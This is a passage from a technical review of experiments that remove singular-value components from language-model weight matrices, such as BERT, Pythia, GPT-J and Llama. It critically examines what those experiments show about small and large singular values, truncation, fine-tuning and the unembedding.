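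In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) found this in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. They used a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on STS-B, a benchmark for rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. They sorted the components of each matrix by singular value, divided them into ten bands and removed one band at a time from all layers.

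Removing the top band lowered performance by 25.4 percent, removing the second lowered it by 6.7 percent, and removing the ninth lowered it by only 0.1 percent. But removing the tenth band, which has the smallest singular values and is the first that ordinary truncation deletes, lowered it by 4.9 percent.

The mean singular value was 2.674 in the top band and 0.353 in the bottom one. If inputs were equally large in all directions and the loss equally sensitive to all of them, damage should be roughly proportional to the squared singular value, and removing the top band should do about 57 times as much damage as removing the bottom one. The measured ratio was about five. These figures are rough, because a benchmark score need not fall in proportion to the loss. The ninth and tenth bands depart more clearly from the prediction, since removing the tenth did about fifty times as much damage as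 removing the ninth, even though its singular values were smaller.

Hsu and colleagues concluded that compression should weight parameters by their effect on the task, and they used Fisher information to do this. Their experiment does not show what the bottom components do or whether they contain anything learned in training.

### A matrix that has learned nothing

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compare each trained weight matrix with a random matrix of the same shape. Because training starts from random weights, they treat agreement between the two as a sign that training did not change that part of the matrix. The final version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

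The comparison rests on a law that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, practically all its singular values lie between

σ₋ = s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ₊ = s√n (1 + √(m/n)),

and their density in this interval is

P(σ) = (n/m) √((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (π s² n σ).

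Each row has length about s√n. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost at right angles to each other, so when there are few rows, every singular value is close to s√n. With more rows, in some combinations the rows reinforce each other and in others they nearly cancel, which widens the interval between the bounds.

For a 1024 × 4096 matrix, √(m/n) is 0.5, and the bounds are 0.5 and 1.5 times the scale s√n. If s is 0.02, the scale is 1.28 and the singular values run from 0.64 to 1.92. In a trained matrix of this shape and scale, a singular value of 3 or 0.2 is an outlier that chance doesn't explain. For a square matrix the lower bound is zero, so its singular values can be unusually large but not unusually small. In a typical small model the attention matrices are square and the MLP projections are not, so only the MLP projections can have small outliers.

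It may seem odd that learning could produce a *small* singular value. Suppose that R is a random matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, and that training teaches the layer to ignore one input direction v. The simplest way to do this is to change R to

W = R − (Rv)vᵀ.

Now Wv is zero, while inputs at right angles to v produce the same output as before. So v is the read direction of a component with singular value zero, the smallest possible, and training alone determined it. But removing this component changes nothing, since its output is already zero. A departure from the Marchenko–Pastur law is evidence that training shaped a component, but we still need to remove the component to find out whether it contributes to the output.

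If the layer only partly suppresses v, the component has a small but nonzero singular value and can still matter when inputs along v are large. *Small Singular Values Matter* proposes its own linear random-matrix model to explain how components with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger values.

### Departures from randomness at both ends

*Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024), an early draft of the study, examines BERT and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. In both models, the query matrices had many singular values above the upper bound and the attention output matrices had few. The authors conclude that training changed the query matrices much more.

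Because singular values cannot reveal small outliers in a square matrix, Staats and colleagues also tested the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of an n-dimensional singular vector follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a vector's entries and that of this normal distribution (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic), then calculated how often a random vector would show a gap at least as large. These p-values average 0.5 for random vectors. In one of Llama's attention output matrices, they fell clearly below 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum. In BERT, the query and attention output matrices departed from randomness mainly at the top of the spectrum, and the MLP up projections at the bottom.

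A low p-value is good evidence of learning, but a value near 0.5 is weak evidence against it, because the test depends on the coordinates used for the vector's entries. Rotating those coordinates can make a distinctive vector's entries look normally distributed, and the residual stream has no privileged basis that would rule out such a rotation.

Next, the authors checked whether the unusual vectors have anything to do with the data. They collected the inputs x to each layer of BERT on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about short passages, and averaged xxᵀ to get the input matrix M. For each read direction vₖ they then found the most similar eigenvector fⱼ of M:

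Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ).

In the up projection of BERT's first block, this overlap was above 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values, and much lower for those inside the Marchenko–Pastur interval. A random direction in BERT's 768-dimensional stream would have an overlap of about 0.12 with the closest of 768 eigenvectors. Averaged over all layers, the overlaps were large in the query, key and up projection matrices and small in the value and attention output matrices.

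The overlap shows that the read directions fit the structure of the inputs, but not that the inputs are large along them, because the maximum is taken over all eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues. Suppose a component has a singular value of 0.5 and its read direction is an eigenvector. Removing the component changes the output by 25 in mean square if the eigenvalue is 100, but by only 0.0025 if the eigenvalue is 0.01.

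### One decile from one type of matrix

Staats and colleagues ran their main test on Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 blocks and a width of 1,024. They divided the spectrum of each matrix into deciles, zeroed one decile in every matrix of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. A decile holds about 102 components per matrix, so each test removes about 2,450 components from the model.

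Removing singular values that depart from the random prediction, whether large or small, raised perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk, the middle part of the spectrum that fits the prediction. The bottom decile of the MLP projections is the important case because it is the only place where a departure at the low end can show up in both the singular values and the singular vectors.

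The draft gives a similar breakdown for BERT fine-tuned on BoolQ. The intact model averaged 73.6 percent correct over five training runs with different random starts. Always answering "yes" gets about 62 percent on this benchmark, so only about 12 points of the score depend on reading the passage. Removing the top decile did the most damage in all six types of matrix. In the up projections, removing the bottom decile also caused a large drop, consistent with the low p-values there.

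Two results didn't follow the random-matrix prediction. The top decile of the up projections mattered most for accuracy even though its singular vectors looked random. The small components of the key matrices looked non-random, but removing them had no significant effect on BoolQ. The proposed explanation is that pretraining stored something in those components that BoolQ doesn't need. The supporting evidence comes from a second benchmark, WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Removing the small key components did affect performance on WiC.

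So a departure from randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a band to affect a given task. Checking for one is a useful way to choose bands to test, and it takes little compute because it requires only the weights. The WiC result also shows that a null result on one benchmark can establish little. A researcher who had tested only BoolQ could easily have dismissed these components as noise.

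### Before and after fine-tuning

Hsu and colleagues found that small components mattered, but Sharma and colleagues had improved some models by removing them from single matrices. Staats and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning explains the difference, since Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their model before removing anything, while Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning.

To test this, they removed one decile of the spectrum at a time from all of BERT's matrices except the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. They ran two versions of the experiment, removing the decile either before or after fine-tuning the pretrained model on BoolQ.

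Removing the top decile caused large drops in accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. Removing the bottom decile before fine-tuning left final accuracy within the spread of the five full-model runs, but removing it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy significantly. According to *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest decile can be the third most influential part of the spectrum when removal follows fine-tuning. The draft concludes that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values and their vectors.

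The experiment shows that one cannot judge a component's importance in a fine-tuned model by deleting it before fine-tuning. But it doesn't support the stronger conclusion about where fine-tuning stores its results, because fine-tuning after a removal also lets the model recover. It trains the remaining weights to compensate for the missing components and, unless the experimenter restricts the rank of the matrices, can fill the deleted directions again. Removing a bottom decile that mattered a great deal in the pretrained model could therefore have no effect on the final accuracy.

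The Pythia experiment is more informative on this point because it tests a pretrained model with no fine-tuning before or after the removal. Small components mattered there too, so their importance doesn't depend on fine-tuning, though fine-tuning may increase it.

Arithmetic is another reason to expect the bottom of the spectrum to look especially affected by fine-tuning. Adding 0.1 to a singular value of 0.1 doubles it, while adding 0.1 to a value of 2 raises it by only 5 percent. An update spread evenly over all components would therefore make up a much larger share of the bottom decile than of the top one, even if small singular values had no special role.

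A more direct test would leave the pretrained weights in place, because zeroing an entire decile removes both what fine-tuning added and what was there before. Let ΔW be the difference between the fine-tuned matrix and the pretrained one. The experimenter would subtract only the part of ΔW that reads and writes within the fine-tuned matrix's bottom decile, then repeat this for each of the other deciles. If accuracy fell most for the bottom decile, this would be good evidence that fine-tuning acts through it.

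Staats and colleagues speculate that removing small components from an aligned model, one trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, might undo the alignment. They did not test an aligned model in this experiment, which used BERT and yes/no questions. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, nevertheless presents the speculation as a finding, citing the study as showing that removing small singular values can increase perplexity, "especially after alignment or downstream fine-tuning".

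### Damage from removing random components

Staats and colleagues found that removing larger parts of the bulk of the spectrum degrades the model considerably. Agreement with the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore doesn't mean that components are useless, and engineers can't delete the whole bulk and keep only the outliers without harming the model.

Their explanation starts from a network in which one matrix, R, stays random and frozen while the other layers train. Suppose the next layer is a matrix B, with no nonlinear function in between. The output depends on the product BR, but training can change only B, so it fits B to all the random components of R. Deleting some of those components afterwards removes signals that B relies on, even though R was never trained.

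The test of this idea used small networks with three hidden layers of 512 units each, trained to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. Multiplying one network's final scores by 15 before the softmax, and reducing the loss to match, kept its weights close to their random start, a condition known as lazy training. A change of 0.1 in a raw score then counts as 1.5, so tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. The lazy network reached 44 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for an ordinary one.

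Matrices that had learned robust features tolerated the removal of small and intermediate singular values well. In the lazy network, the same kind of removal destroyed details that later layers depended on. Such a small image classifier is very different from a language model, but it is enough to establish that a network can depend on a component even if training stored no information in that component's weights. Damage after a removal is therefore evidence only of the dependence.

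This limits what the language model experiments can establish, but it doesn't undermine their main comparison. In Pythia, removing outliers did much more damage than removing an equal number of bulk components, so the network's general dependence on all its components can't fully explain the damage. However, the lazy network shows that a component isn't necessarily safe to delete just because it looks random.

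### How much each decile removes

Each decile contains the same number of components, but some deciles contain far more of the matrix than others. A natural measure is the sum of squared singular values. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the following shares for purely random matrices:

| Shape | Share in the top decile | Share in the bottom decile |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 4096 | about 19 percent | about 3 percent |
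| 1024 × 1024 | about 31 percent | about 0.08 percent |

Even in an untrained square matrix, removing the top decile of singular values takes away nearly 400 times as much squared weight as removing the bottom decile. Outliers from training increase this imbalance. Removing the top decile does the most damage in every type of matrix, but Staats and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected, given how much more weight is removed.

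The shape of the matrix affects the bottom decile even more. Removing that decile from a square query matrix barely changes the matrix, so the removal would have a visible effect only if the inputs were very large or the output were very sensitive. The same removal from an MLP projection deletes a share about forty times as large. Part of the difference between the bottom deciles of MLP and attention matrices may therefore come from their shapes rather than from what the layers have learned. Reporting the size of the change in the layer's output alongside each effect would help.

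Removing the bottom decile takes away less of the matrix than removing any decile in the bulk, yet it does more damage, so the amount removed can't explain the difference. The finding that small components matter more than the bulk is therefore much better supported than the corresponding finding for the top decile. The same is true of Hsu and colleagues' comparison between the ninth and tenth bands.

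Very large activations along the bottom decile's read directions may still explain the effect. A size-matched control at the layer's output, similar to the one Xu uses for the unembedding, would help test this, but the decile experiments compare deciles only with each other.

Staats and colleagues call their matrix M the activation covariance, but their formula averages xxᵀ without subtracting the mean input. If the mean is large, the leading eigenvector of M points roughly along it, and zeroing a component whose input vector lies near this direction removes something close to a fixed bias. Repeating the test with each component's output set to its mean instead of zero would show how much of the effect of removing the bottom decile comes from this constant part.

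### Locating the effect within the model

Removing a decile from every layer at once has an effect large enough to measure, but it mixes the contributions of the individual layers. From the second block onwards, each edited matrix also receives inputs that earlier edits have altered.

The cross terms in the second-order formula for the loss can make the combined effect of several removals much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that removing a decile from any one of Pythia's 24 layers raises the loss by 0.01, and that each pair of removals adds another 0.002. The single removals then add 0.24 and the 276 pairs add 0.55, so removing the decile from every layer raises the loss by 0.79. One critical layer and 23 unimportant ones could produce the same total. Removing the decile from each layer separately would distinguish these cases, and comparing the sum of the 24 results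 with the joint result would show how strongly the layers interact.

Removing a decile from a single matrix doesn't show which of the decile's 102 components matter. Each might contribute a little to the damage, or removing just one might cause nearly all of it. An experimenter can split the decile in half, test each half, and keep splitting the more damaging one. If one component is responsible, seven rounds are enough to find it. If the damage is spread out, or if any one of several components is enough to keep the behaviour intact, the effect will shrink or disappear as the groups get smaller.

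Searching for single components makes the most sense where the singular values are well separated, as genuine outliers usually are. The smallest singular values of a large square matrix crowd together near zero, so their individual singular vectors are unstable.

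## When removing components from one matrix improves the model

Most of the removals described so far damaged the model or left it about the same. Sharma and colleagues found that truncating a single, well-chosen matrix can raise a model's accuracy without further training. The deleted components must therefore have been lowering accuracy on the questions in that test. They also describe the small components as noise, which is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

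### Searching for a helpful truncation

The method is called layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). Three choices specify an edit: the type of matrix (query, key, value, attention output, MLP input or MLP output), the layer, and the fraction ρ of the components to keep. The experimenter replaces the chosen matrix with its truncated version, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, measures accuracy on a set of questions, and then restores the original matrix. After trying every combination, the experimenter keeps the edit with the highest accuracy.

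In the main experiments, Sharma and colleagues searched only the two MLP matrices in each layer and seven values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.9. GPT-J has 28 layers, so they tried at least 392 edits per task. Some of the chosen edits use ρ = 0.4, which is missing from the published list of values. They used 20 percent of the questions to choose the edit and report its accuracy on the other 80 percent.

The best-known result is for GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts from Wikidata, each phrased in three ways. One question asks for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, and the model has to produce "French" as the next token. The best single-matrix edit kept 1 percent of the components in the last layer's MLP input matrix, about 40 of 4,096, and raised accuracy from 13.3 to 24.1 percent. The truncation also caused the small rise in perplexity mentioned earlier, which Sharma and colleagues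 measured on held-out text from the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. A greedy search that truncated several layers by different amounts raised CounterFact accuracy to 29.2 percent.

The effect depends heavily on the layer. Truncating an MLP matrix in GPT-J's early layers raised the loss on CounterFact. From about layer 20 onwards, it lowered the loss, most clearly for the MLP input matrix. Attention matrices also tolerated severe truncation, but with little gain. One likely reason for the difference between early and late layers is that an early layer's output feeds into every later layer, so an early error spreads, while an edit to the last layer changes little besides the next-token scores.

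The best layer to edit and the size of the gain vary with the task and the model, though. When GPT-J predicted a person's gender from a short biography, the best edit was in the middle of the network, at layer 14, and raised accuracy from 70.9 to 97.5 percent. On HotPotQA, which has open-ended questions with longer answers, the selected edit changed accuracy from 19.6 to 19.5 percent. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CounterFact rose only from 35.6 to 37.6 percent.

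### What the small components predict

To find out what truncation had removed, Sharma and colleagues took the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation and rebuilt the matrix from its small components alone. The unedited model usually answers these questions with a frequent word such as "the" or "of". With only the small components, the model sometimes did the same and sometimes gave a wrong answer of the right kind. For example, it named Portuguese instead of Russian as the original language of *Hussar Ballad*, and gave Emmanuelle Devos's profession as teacher instead of actor. As the researchers added larger components back, the answers shifted towards frequent words.

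Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement to a conflict between the large and small components, which favour different answers and so let a generic word win. For example, the large components alone might give "Dutch", "the" and "French" scores of 3, 2 and 0, while the small ones give them 0, 2 and 3. The large components alone would produce "Dutch" and the small ones "French", but together they give 3, 4 and 3, so the model answers "the". Deleting the small components restores "Dutch", an effect the researchers call denoising.

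Scores add up this way only if nothing nonlinear follows the matrix. Most of the best edits changed the MLP input matrix, whose output goes through a nonlinear function, so the small components can behave differently alone than alongside the large ones. The test also needs a comparison with the whole matrix set to zero, because the rest of GPT-J still processes the question and may be the reason the answer is a language. If the model still names Portuguese in that comparison, the small components didn't encode that answer.

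Sharma and colleagues also counted how often each fact's subject and answer appear together in the Pile. The facts that truncation recovered were mostly rare ones, which they take as a sign that denoising makes weakly learned facts accessible. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that truncation merely lowers the score of "the". This would mostly help with facts whose correct answers had scored slightly lower than "the", and the answers to the model's best-learned facts already scored higher. It would also explain why correct answers stayed correct as the truncation became more severe, until performance dipped at 99.95 percent.

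Two further checks suggest that the gain doesn't depend much on singular vectors. Deleting the layer sometimes worked better than keeping its full matrix, though not as well as truncating the matrix. Setting the individual weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, without SVD, improved GPT-J on CounterFact in a similar way. So the benefit may come largely from weakening a late MLP layer, by whatever means. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant below one would test this directly. Even if truncation did better than all these alternatives, the result would apply to about 4,056 components as a group, and some of them might be useful on the same questions.

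In the band removals in Pythia, the smallest components of the MLP matrices mattered more than the bulk, so small components are not always unimportant. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends LASER to tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), nevertheless describes small singular values in general as belonging to "less important or noisy components".

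### Why generic answers might sit in small components

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) offer a theory of why truncation can help. They distinguish distributional associations, which are predictions that depend only on the last token, such as "the" after "in", from predictions that combine information from several places in the text.

Chen and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences that each contain a trigger character. Half the time a target character follows the trigger, and half the time a noise character does. The target changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find it in the text, while the noise character is always the same, so the model can memorize it. The trained model predicted the noise character about half the time, in line with its training data. When they deleted the second MLP, the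 model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98.

The MLP learned the noise association because the association is easier for the MLP to learn than for attention. Chen and colleagues analysed the first step of training in a simplified model with N ordinary characters. The MLP's matrix receives the trigger character directly, so a modest number of sequences is enough to raise the noise character's score. Attention's value matrix receives an average over the whole sequence, where the signal is about N times weaker, so it needs on the order of N sequences to learn the same association reliably. Once the MLP predicts the noise, the next training step pushes attention towards the target.

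This explains why deleting an MLP can help, but not why the noise should be in the *small* components. For that, Chen and colleagues studied a single matrix with no MLP and two possible inputs, and proved that truncating it to rank one removes the noise. An example shows why. Input A should lead to answer a 70 percent of the time and to the noise token 30 percent of the time, and input B to answer b and the noise token in the same proportions. After some training, the matrix might assign these scores:

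| Input | Answer a | Answer b | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.28 | −3.72 | 1.44 |
| B | −3.72 | 2.28 | 1.44 |

For input A, the softmax assigns 70 percent to answer a, 0.2 percent to answer b and 30 percent to the noise token, which closely matches the data. The matrix has two singular components. The top one, with singular value 6, adds 3 to the right answer's logit, subtracts 3 from the wrong answer's and leaves the noise token's unchanged. The bottom one, with singular value 2.5, subtracts 0.72 from both answers' logits and adds 1.44 to the noise token's, whatever the input. Training keeps enlarging the top component because the wrong answer never occurs, so lowering its probability always reduces the loss a little. The bottom component stays smaller because it only has to grow enough to hold the noise token at 30 percent.

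Truncating to rank one leaves scores of 3, −3 and 0, and raises the probability of the right answer from 70 to 95 percent. This is an improvement if only right answers count, but the average loss on the data the model was trained to predict rises from 0.61 to 0.95, because the noise token still occurs 30 percent of the time and the model now gives it a probability of less than 5 percent.

### Better answers and worse prediction

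The same trade-off appears in a real language model. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" a probability of 0.079. After Chen and colleagues truncated the MLP input matrix of the last layer to 1.25 percent of its rank, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. The unedited model had continued with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical and names the right country, but a benchmark that checks only the next token would count the edit as correcting a mistake.

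Such an edit raises the loss on ordinary text. When the next word is "Spain", the loss falls by 1.3, and when it is "the", the loss rises by 2.9. If these were the only two possible next words, the edit would raise the average loss whenever "the" came next more than about 31 percent of the time. GPT-J's higher perplexity after truncation is probably the combined effect of many such changes, which lower the loss on some words and raise it on others.

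Changing the prompt can have the same effect as truncation. The full Pythia-1B answers "Spain" when prompted with "Madrid is located in the country of". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one worked example. With four examples it lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 77.0 percent, and with eight from 82.7 to 82.3. Llama 3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. The same components therefore reduced accuracy when the prompt had one example but helped slightly when it had more. Much of what truncation corrects seems to be the form of the answer, which worked examples also show.

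Accuracy can improve while loss gets worse on the same questions. When truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy on the gender task to 97.5 percent, the loss on the correct answer rose from 3.86 to 4.20. Accuracy here depends only on which of the words "male" and "female" has the higher probability, while the loss depends on the correct word's probability among all tokens. A loss of 4.20 corresponds to a probability of 1.5 percent, and the answer still counts as correct if the other word's probability is lower.

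### Picking the best of several hundred edits

A search through hundreds of removals will find some that look good by chance. If each of 392 truncations changed whether the model was right on 10 percent of the questions, at random and equally often in each direction, the change in accuracy on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the truncations were also independent, the best one would typically appear to gain about 9 points, even though none improved the model. With roughly 13,000 questions, the number Sharma and colleagues used to choose their edit for CounterFact, the best would typically appear to gain less than one point. Chance selection therefore can't explain GPT-J's gain of 11 points, which also held on questions they hadn't used in the search.

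Small gains are weaker evidence than large ones here, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer, matrix and rank for each data set and don't describe a held-out split. This hardly matters for the large change in the Madrid example, but Llama's gains of about one point on GSM8K are small enough to be due to chance.

*Compress to Impress* uses gradients to shorten the search. From 100 examples, it computes how the loss changes with each singular value, adds up the negative gradients among the 20 smallest singular values of each matrix, and tries truncating only the five matrices with the most negative totals. (*GRASP* (2025) derives the same gradient for use in compression.) On CounterFact, this shortcut found an edit as good as the full search did. On the gender task, it missed the best matrix, and accuracy reached 81.0 percent instead of 97.5. This isn't surprising, because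 a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the singular values, and LASER often deletes 99 percent of the components. The apparently reversed sign in the pruning rule, described earlier, may also contribute.

The paper also shows that the choice of edit can depend heavily on the questions used to select it. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a claim is true, GPT-J scored 50.2 percent before truncation. An edit selected on the full validation set raised this to 56.2 percent, but one selected on 100 random questions raised it only to 50.4. On epistemic reasoning, the edit selected on the smaller sample did far better, scoring 62.6 percent against 38.3. *Compress to Impress* suggests that the original search chose a poor edit because it relied on the first 20 percent of this small and noisy data set.

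GPT-J's score on epistemic reasoning may have jumped simply because the truncation switched the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The task has only two possible answers, and before any edit GPT-J and RoBERTa, a quite different model, both score exactly 37.1 percent, as they would if each always gave the rarer answer. A model that always gave the other answer would score 62.9 percent, which is exactly the best result that *Compress to Impress* reports for GPT-J. Counting how often the edited model gives each answer would show whether this is what happened.

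The other main result in *Compress to Impress* is that cutting a matrix into blocks of rows and truncating each block separately improved on ordinary LASER by an average of 3.6 points across GPT-J's eight tasks. About 85 percent of that improvement comes from one data set, epistemic reasoning. Ordinary truncation did almost as well on that data set once the experimenters used 100 random questions to select the edit, so it's doubtful that the blocks were responsible for the improvement.

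Testing an edit on held-out questions guards against overestimating the gain, but it can't show whether the gain depends on the question format or the balance of answers, because both match the questions used for the search. A stronger check would be to test the selected edit on the same facts or skills in a different format.

### Intruder dimensions and graded scaling

Harmful components can also be at the top of the spectrum. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, giving

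W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where r is the rank of the addition and α is a scaling constant. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of such matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector y of the new matrix an intruder dimension if it has a low cosine with every singular vector xᵢ of the old one:

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

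for some threshold ε. They looked at the ten top singular vectors of each matrix in Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa. LoRA produced many intruders there, while full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, produced almost none even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. As LoRA training goes on, an intruder's singular value grows and it moves up the spectrum.

An "intruder" direction can already be present in the original matrix, because a vector can be spread over thousands of the old singular vectors and have a low cosine with each of them. With a threshold of 0.9, even a vector that had only rotated 45 degrees between two old ones with nearly equal singular values would count as an intruder, since its cosine with both is 0.71. A threshold of 0.6 excludes that case.

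To test what the intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their singular values after fine-tuning. Multiplying a singular value σ by a factor λ gives

W′ = W + (λ − 1) σuvᵀ.

Setting λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, λ = 0 removes the component, and values in between weaken it. Scaling down the high-ranking intruders greatly reduced the loss on pretraining text and only minimally hurt performance on the fine-tuning task. Scaling down other singular vectors didn't have this benefit. Fine-tuned models often lose some general language ability, which researchers call forgetting, and in this experiment much of LoRA's forgetting came from these few components.

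This is stronger evidence about particular components than the CounterFact result. The definition of an intruder uses only the weights, so nobody had to search for removals that lowered the loss. The comparison with other singular vectors also makes it unlikely that reducing just any large component would have had the same effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured both general prediction and the fine-tuning task, so they could see that the intruders harmed general prediction but helped slightly with the task.

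Graded scaling can also reveal an effect that complete removal hides. To second order, the change in loss has the form

ΔL ≈ −a(1 − λ) + ½ b(1 − λ)².

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, removing the component raises the loss by 0.05, and an experimenter who tried only removal would conclude that the model needs it. But scaling the component by λ = 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.04, so the component is useful but too strong. Smaller edits also keep the residual stream closer to what the later layers received in training. LASER only sets singular values to zero, so its results can't distinguish components that do harm at any strength from components that are merely too strong for the test prompts.

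## Removing directions just before the output

Later layers may amplify or cancel a change to a matrix inside the network before it reaches the prediction. Only the softmax comes after the unembedding, so a researcher can use the new logits to calculate the exact effect of a removal there, without rerunning any layers.

The edit is also easier to interpret here. Deleting a component from a matrix inside the network leaves its read direction in the residual stream, where other matrices still receive it. Only the unembedding reads the final hidden state (the residual stream after the last block), so deleting a component from the unembedding is equivalent to deleting its read direction from the state. The one complication is the normalisation step just before the unembedding, because a removal can change the state's overall size and the model would then rescale everything that remains. Xu holds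 the scale at its original value in the main experiment and recomputes it in a separate check.

### Moving the logits and changing the prediction

Ranking directions by singular value assumes that a change which moves the logits less also matters less. To test this, Xu measures every change in two ways. The logit distance D is the sum of the squared logit changes, after subtracting their average over the vocabulary. The prediction change is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. For small changes it is close to half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, which Xu calls the Fisher term F. Both D and F are sums over all pairs of tokens s and t:

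D = (1/V) Σ (Δℓₛ − Δℓₜ)²

F = ½ Σ pₛ pₜ (Δℓₛ − Δℓₜ)²

Here V is the vocabulary size. D counts every pair equally, and nearly all pairs involve tokens with almost no chance of coming next. F weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few plausible tokens.

Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", after which a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of about one half each. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.2 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.2 gives D = 0.08 and F = 0.02, and the probability of "cup" rises to 60 percent. Raising both logits by 0.2 gives almost the same D, but F is nearly zero because the odds between the two words stay the same. If one logit rises by 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.0001 each, D is again 0.08 but F is only 0.000004.

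For a single component, the ratio of the two measures doesn't depend on the singular value at all. A change along the read direction vᵢ moves the logits by some multiple of σᵢuᵢ, so σᵢ² appears in both F and D and cancels:

F / D = ½ Varₚ(uᵢ).

Varₚ is the variance of the entries of uᵢ, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The singular value determines how far a change of a given length moves the logits, but not how much each unit of that movement affects the prediction. To compare bands, Xu divides each band's F/D by the F/D for random directions. A result of 1 means the band affects the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as random directions do.

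### The bottom band in ten models

Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model processed 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu used 512 of the documents to calculate average states and the other 1,024 to measure effects.

Xu sorts the unembedding's read directions by singular value and divides them into twenty bands of 5 percent each. A band has 26 directions in the smallest model and 205 in the largest. Xu then applies mean replacement to one band at a time and compares the result with that of size-matched changes in eight random subspaces.

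In every model, the random changes moved the logits further than changes of the same length in the bottom band, as expected from the band's small singular values. But the bottom-band changes altered the prediction several times as much on average. Depending on the model, they replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes. They also reduced the share of documents where the most probable token was correct by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the random changes.

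The bottom band affected the prediction about 12 to 38 times as much as random directions per unit of logit distance. Over most of the spectrum, the effect per unit stayed within about a factor of two of that of random directions, then rose steeply over the last few bands. Neighbouring singular values at the edge of the bottom band differ by less than 0.3 percent, so the 5 percent boundary is arbitrary and the result doesn't single out any particular direction.

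Xu fixed many of the comparisons before looking at their outcomes, so chance selection is less of a concern than in a search over hundreds of edits. Xu also repeated the test at earlier positions in the text, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models, for a total of 56 combinations of model, text and position. The ratio peaked at the bottom band in all 56, and the comparison at equal length failed in only one, Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

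### An average carried by a tenth of the documents

The average hides a very uneven distribution. Xu defines a document's loss excess as the rise in loss from the band's change minus the average rise from the random changes. Its median was between −0.13 and 0.02 in every model, so in a typical document removing the bottom band did no more harm than removing random directions. The tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63 to 115 percent of the total. (The share can exceed 100 percent because some documents have a negative excess. If one document has an excess of 1 and nine have −0.01, the total is 0.91, and the one document accounts for 110 percent of it.)

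How typical the effect looks also depends on the measure. Per unit of logit distance, removing the bottom band had more effect than removing random directions in 83 to 93 percent of documents. Its total effect on the prediction was larger in only 47 to 68 percent, because it moved the logits much less. A paper that reported only the average loss would suggest that the model generally depends on these directions, whereas the median alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

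In the affected documents, the unembedding rows of the two most probable next tokens, w₁ and w₂, differ by a vector that lies unusually heavily in the bottom band. The final state determines the odds between the two tokens through w₁ − w₂, so a band can affect those odds only to the extent that this difference lies within it. A random difference would have 5 percent of its squared length in the bottom band. For the two leading tokens the share was several times as large, for example 18 to 28 percent at the earlier positions in web text. When Xu sorted the documents by this share, the average loss excess was near zero or negative in groups below 5 percent and rose only above that level.

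This can happen even though the singular values are small. The square of a singular value is the sum of all tokens' squared coordinates along that direction, so it is small when the vocabulary varies little there. A few common words may still differ from each other along it. Frequency accounts for most of the effect. Two tokens drawn according to how often the model predicts them had 7 to 11 times the share of two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The share for the actual candidates was another 29 to 59 percent larger. Spelling variants such as "Cup" and "cup" can't explain this, since they were the leading pair in only 126 of 10,240 cases.

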